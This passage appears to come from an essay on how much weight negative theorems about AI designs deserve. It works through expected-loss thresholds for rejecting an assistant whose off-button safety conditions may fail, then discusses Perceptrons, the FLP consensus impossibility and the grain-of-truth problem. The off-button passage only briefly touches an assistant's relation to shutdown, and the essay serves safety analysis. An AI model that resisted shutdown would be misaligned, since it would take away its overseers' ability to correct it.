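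The 0.6 matters more, and it is the hardest number to justify. Changing it to 0.1 gives a total of 0.59, and changing it to 0.9 gives 0.95. Using one figure for every kind of flaw is also crude. For example, a condition may fail because the assistant can't affect its off button, which makes the assistant safer. Using 0.3 whenever the conditions fail, and 0.6 for other flaws, lowers the total to 0.73.

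The example also assumes that a sound argument makes failure certain. If the theorem shows only that two thirds of a class of designs fail, and the analyst has good reason to treat this design as typical, P(X | A) is 2/3 and the total is 0.64.

### What each mistake costs

Whether a 0.82 probability of failure is high enough to reject the assistant depends on how bad a false rejection would be compared with a false acceptance. If a false rejection causes a loss of R, a false acceptance causes a loss of C, and a correct decision causes no loss, then rejecting the assistant has an expected loss of 0.18R and accepting it has an expected loss of 0.82C. Rejection is therefore better unless R is more than about 4.5 times C. In general, rejection is better when the probability of failure is above R/(R + C).

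This also helps the company decide which doubts to investigate. If a false rejection is five times as bad as a false acceptance, the threshold is 0.83. The company should then accept the assistant at 0.82, and a perfect proof check wouldn't change that, but greater confidence in the conditions could. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the company should reject the assistant even if the argument is unsound, since the probability would still be 0.6.

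When failure would be irreversible and very harmful, weak evidence can be enough to reject a design. If a false acceptance does 100 times as much harm as a false rejection, rejection is justified once the probability of failure exceeds about 1 per cent. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends this kind of reasoning by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of danger before it exploded, though they too had no large statistical trials to rely on. The paper argues that such decisions have to rely on rough and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice.

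One objection is that the same reasoning would let anyone block anything by claiming it might cause a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That answers the objection for AI in general, but an analyst who wants to reject a particular design still has to show that its probability of causing a disaster isn't tiny.

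The risk of irreversible failure is often a better reason to delay a design than to abandon it. Suppose a design has a 5 per cent chance of failing, success is worth 10 and failure loses 100. Building it now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, while abandoning it is worth 0. But if a year's delay reduces the value by 1 and lets researchers find out for certain whether the design is safe, waiting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5. If no research could settle the question, the delay would gain nothing.

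The case for rejecting a design is much weaker when the company would replace it with something it understands no better. If the replacement has a 0.6 chance of lacking the safety property, switching lowers the chance of failure by only 0.22, whereas using no assistant would lower it by 0.82. If the replacement's chance is 0.85, switching makes failure more likely. An unexamined design can look safer because nobody has looked for a theorem against it. A company that rejects only designs it has analysed may therefore end up with worse ones.

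Ord and colleagues faced the related objection that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They replied that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the expected losses cancel. A good argument against an AI design does give a mechanism, so the losses cancel only if the alternative is about as likely to fail, through the same mechanism or another.

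### Neural networks with one layer

To estimate how far a negative theorem applies, an analyst can look at what earlier ones turned out to exclude. The best-known example in AI comes from *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969). A perceptron is a simple machine that decides whether a picture fits a pattern. It runs many small tests on the picture, multiplies each result by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold.

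Minsky and Papert proved that if each test covers only a small region, no perceptron can always tell whether a figure is all in one piece. Their proof uses a long figure made of two separate pieces. Changing either end joins the pieces, but changing both leaves them separate. If the total for the original figure is 1 below the threshold and either change adds 2, each change alone correctly takes the total above the threshold. Because no test covers both ends, making both changes adds 4. This puts the total 3 above the threshold, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as being in one piece.

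The same arithmetic shows that a machine weighing two inputs separately can't tell whether they differ. If either input alone takes the total above the threshold, both together take it higher. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, described a later neural network that learned this task after 2,232 rounds of training. That doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only networks with one layer.

Minsky and Papert had only a conjecture about networks with more layers. In a passage that Quotewise reproduces, they called it an important research problem to "elucidate (or reject)" their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". They allowed that somebody might discover a powerful theorem about how such networks learn. The passage is in the book's last chapter, which the notes *reading perceptron book* describe as mostly interpretation.

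Many readers nevertheless took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general. According to the course text *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, researchers almost completely abandoned the field for more than a decade, although the theorems were correct. Papert later wrote that he and Minsky had proved "something much less" than people thought. He accepted that the book had misleadingly suggested that one-layer networks were the heart of the subject, but pointed out that more than half of it was about what perceptrons can do.

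Minsky and Papert's conjecture about more complicated networks deserved less weight than their theorems, even though they were experts. Papert recalled that after years of working on perceptrons, they sometimes needed years more to prove an intuition or find that it was seriously flawed. If their intuitions about the simplest networks were that unreliable, their intuition about more complicated ones was weak evidence.

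The mistake also took a long time to correct. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) describes a controversy that researchers settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s. He argues that once a field has settled such a dispute, the losing side finds it increasingly hard to make its case seem plausible. A false rejection by a whole field can therefore do much more harm than one by a single company, because fewer people are left to discover the error.

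### Agreement with one faulty computer

A more careful example comes from computer networks. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) considers a group of computer processes that each start with a 0 or a 1 and have to agree on one of them. A group of databases faces the same problem when deciding whether to record a payment. In the paper's model, messages always arrive but can take any length of time. The processes have no synchronised clocks and can't tell whether a silent process has stopped or is just slow.

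Fischer and colleagues proved that if even one process might stop, no protocol can guarantee a decision. They first showed that the outcome must sometimes be open at the start. The starting values can be changed one process at a time, from a case where the group must choose 0 to one where it must choose 1. If no case were open, two neighbouring cases would have different outcomes even though only one process's starting value differed. But if that process stopped immediately, the others couldn't tell the two cases apart and would make the same choice in both.

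They then showed that the next message due can always be delivered in an order that keeps the outcome open. Repeating this produces an endless run in which the group never decides. Every message arrives and no process stops in this run, so the mere possibility of a failure is enough to prevent a guarantee.

The theorem is still correct, but it didn't show that computers can't agree in practice, as Fischer and colleagues said. They suggested making more realistic assumptions about timing or requiring less of the solution. The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (2008) notes that researchers already knew how to reach agreement in networks with reliable timing. Fischer and colleagues also gave a protocol that always reaches a decision if more than half the processes are working at the start and none stops later.

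A designer can also require only that the group decides with probability 1. Suppose a protocol works in rounds, and each round has an even chance of producing agreement. The chance of no decision after 20 rounds is then about one in a million. An endless run is still possible, but its probability is zero.

The theorem was useful to designers because it showed which conditions they could change. Fischer and colleagues observed that protocols already in use seemed to have a "window of vulnerability", in which one slow process could hold up all the others. The theorem explained why every protocol of this kind has such a window, so designers could stop trying to eliminate it. Whether a relaxed requirement is good enough depends on the task. A payment that occasionally takes a few seconds longer may be acceptable, but an AI that eventually stops might do a lot of damage before it does.

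### Agents that predict one another

Negative results about reasoning agents can also rule out less than they seem to. Suppose several players in a repeated game each start with beliefs about how the others might play, and choose the best response to those beliefs. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that if each player gives some probability to what the others will really do (a "grain of truth"), they will approach an equilibrium, where nobody could gain more than a tiny amount by switching strategy.

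It is hard to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. If the set consists of the strategies that cooperate until a chosen round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on, the best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the set. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response may no longer be in the set.

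Before 2016, researchers had solved the problem only for small sets like this one, and had proved several results showing that certain desirable properties can't all hold together. A reader could easily have concluded that ideal agents can't model others as capable as themselves.

Leike and colleagues found a much larger set by using reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then output whichever is less likely according to the answer. Any definite answer would be wrong, as in Turing's argument about halting. But a reflective oracle may answer at random when the two probabilities are equal. If it answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the probabilities are equal and the random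 answer is allowed.

The resulting set contains every computable strategy and the best responses the agents need. No ordinary program can compute such an oracle exactly. A program can produce successive guesses that approach the right answers, but nobody can tell how close a given guess is. The solution therefore shows that agents with consistent beliefs about one another can exist in theory, but it doesn't provide a practical way to build them.

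The positive result also needed correction. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write that the 2016 paper "did not fully correctly formulate or prove" a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Kalai and Lehrer's players know the rules of the game and choose the best response to their beliefs. The 2016 paper concentrated on players who don't know the rules, and who may avoid risky experiments and so never learn to play well. Its players therefore pick one possible explanation at random, weighted by how likely it seems, and act for a while as if it were true.

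The 2016 paper announced a solution to the "full" problem, but part of what it proved was about a different kind of player. Nine years later, Wyeth and colleagues proved the missing result for players who know the game. Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor worked on both papers, so they helped to correct their own claim.

### Why three cases give no error rate

In all three cases, the negative theorems left more possibilities open than a hasty reader might have thought. These cases don't show that most impossibility results mislead people, because they are well known partly for their surprising later history. If people had misread 20 out of 1,000 impossibility results, and historians wrote only about those 20, anyone who read three of the histories would find a misreading every time, even though the true rate was 2 per cent.

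Even three cases drawn at random would be weak evidence of how often people misread impossibility results. If people misread 40 per cent of them, all three cases would be misread about 6 per cent of the time, so three out of three wouldn't clearly rule out a rate that low.

It is also unclear what counts as an error. The theorem about one-layer perceptrons was right, the conjecture about more layers was wrong, and many readers drew stronger conclusions than either. Fischer and colleagues proved a correct theorem and stated its limits clearly. To estimate an error rate, researchers would need a list of impossibility results chosen without regard to how they turned out, and a record of what people at the time thought each one excluded.
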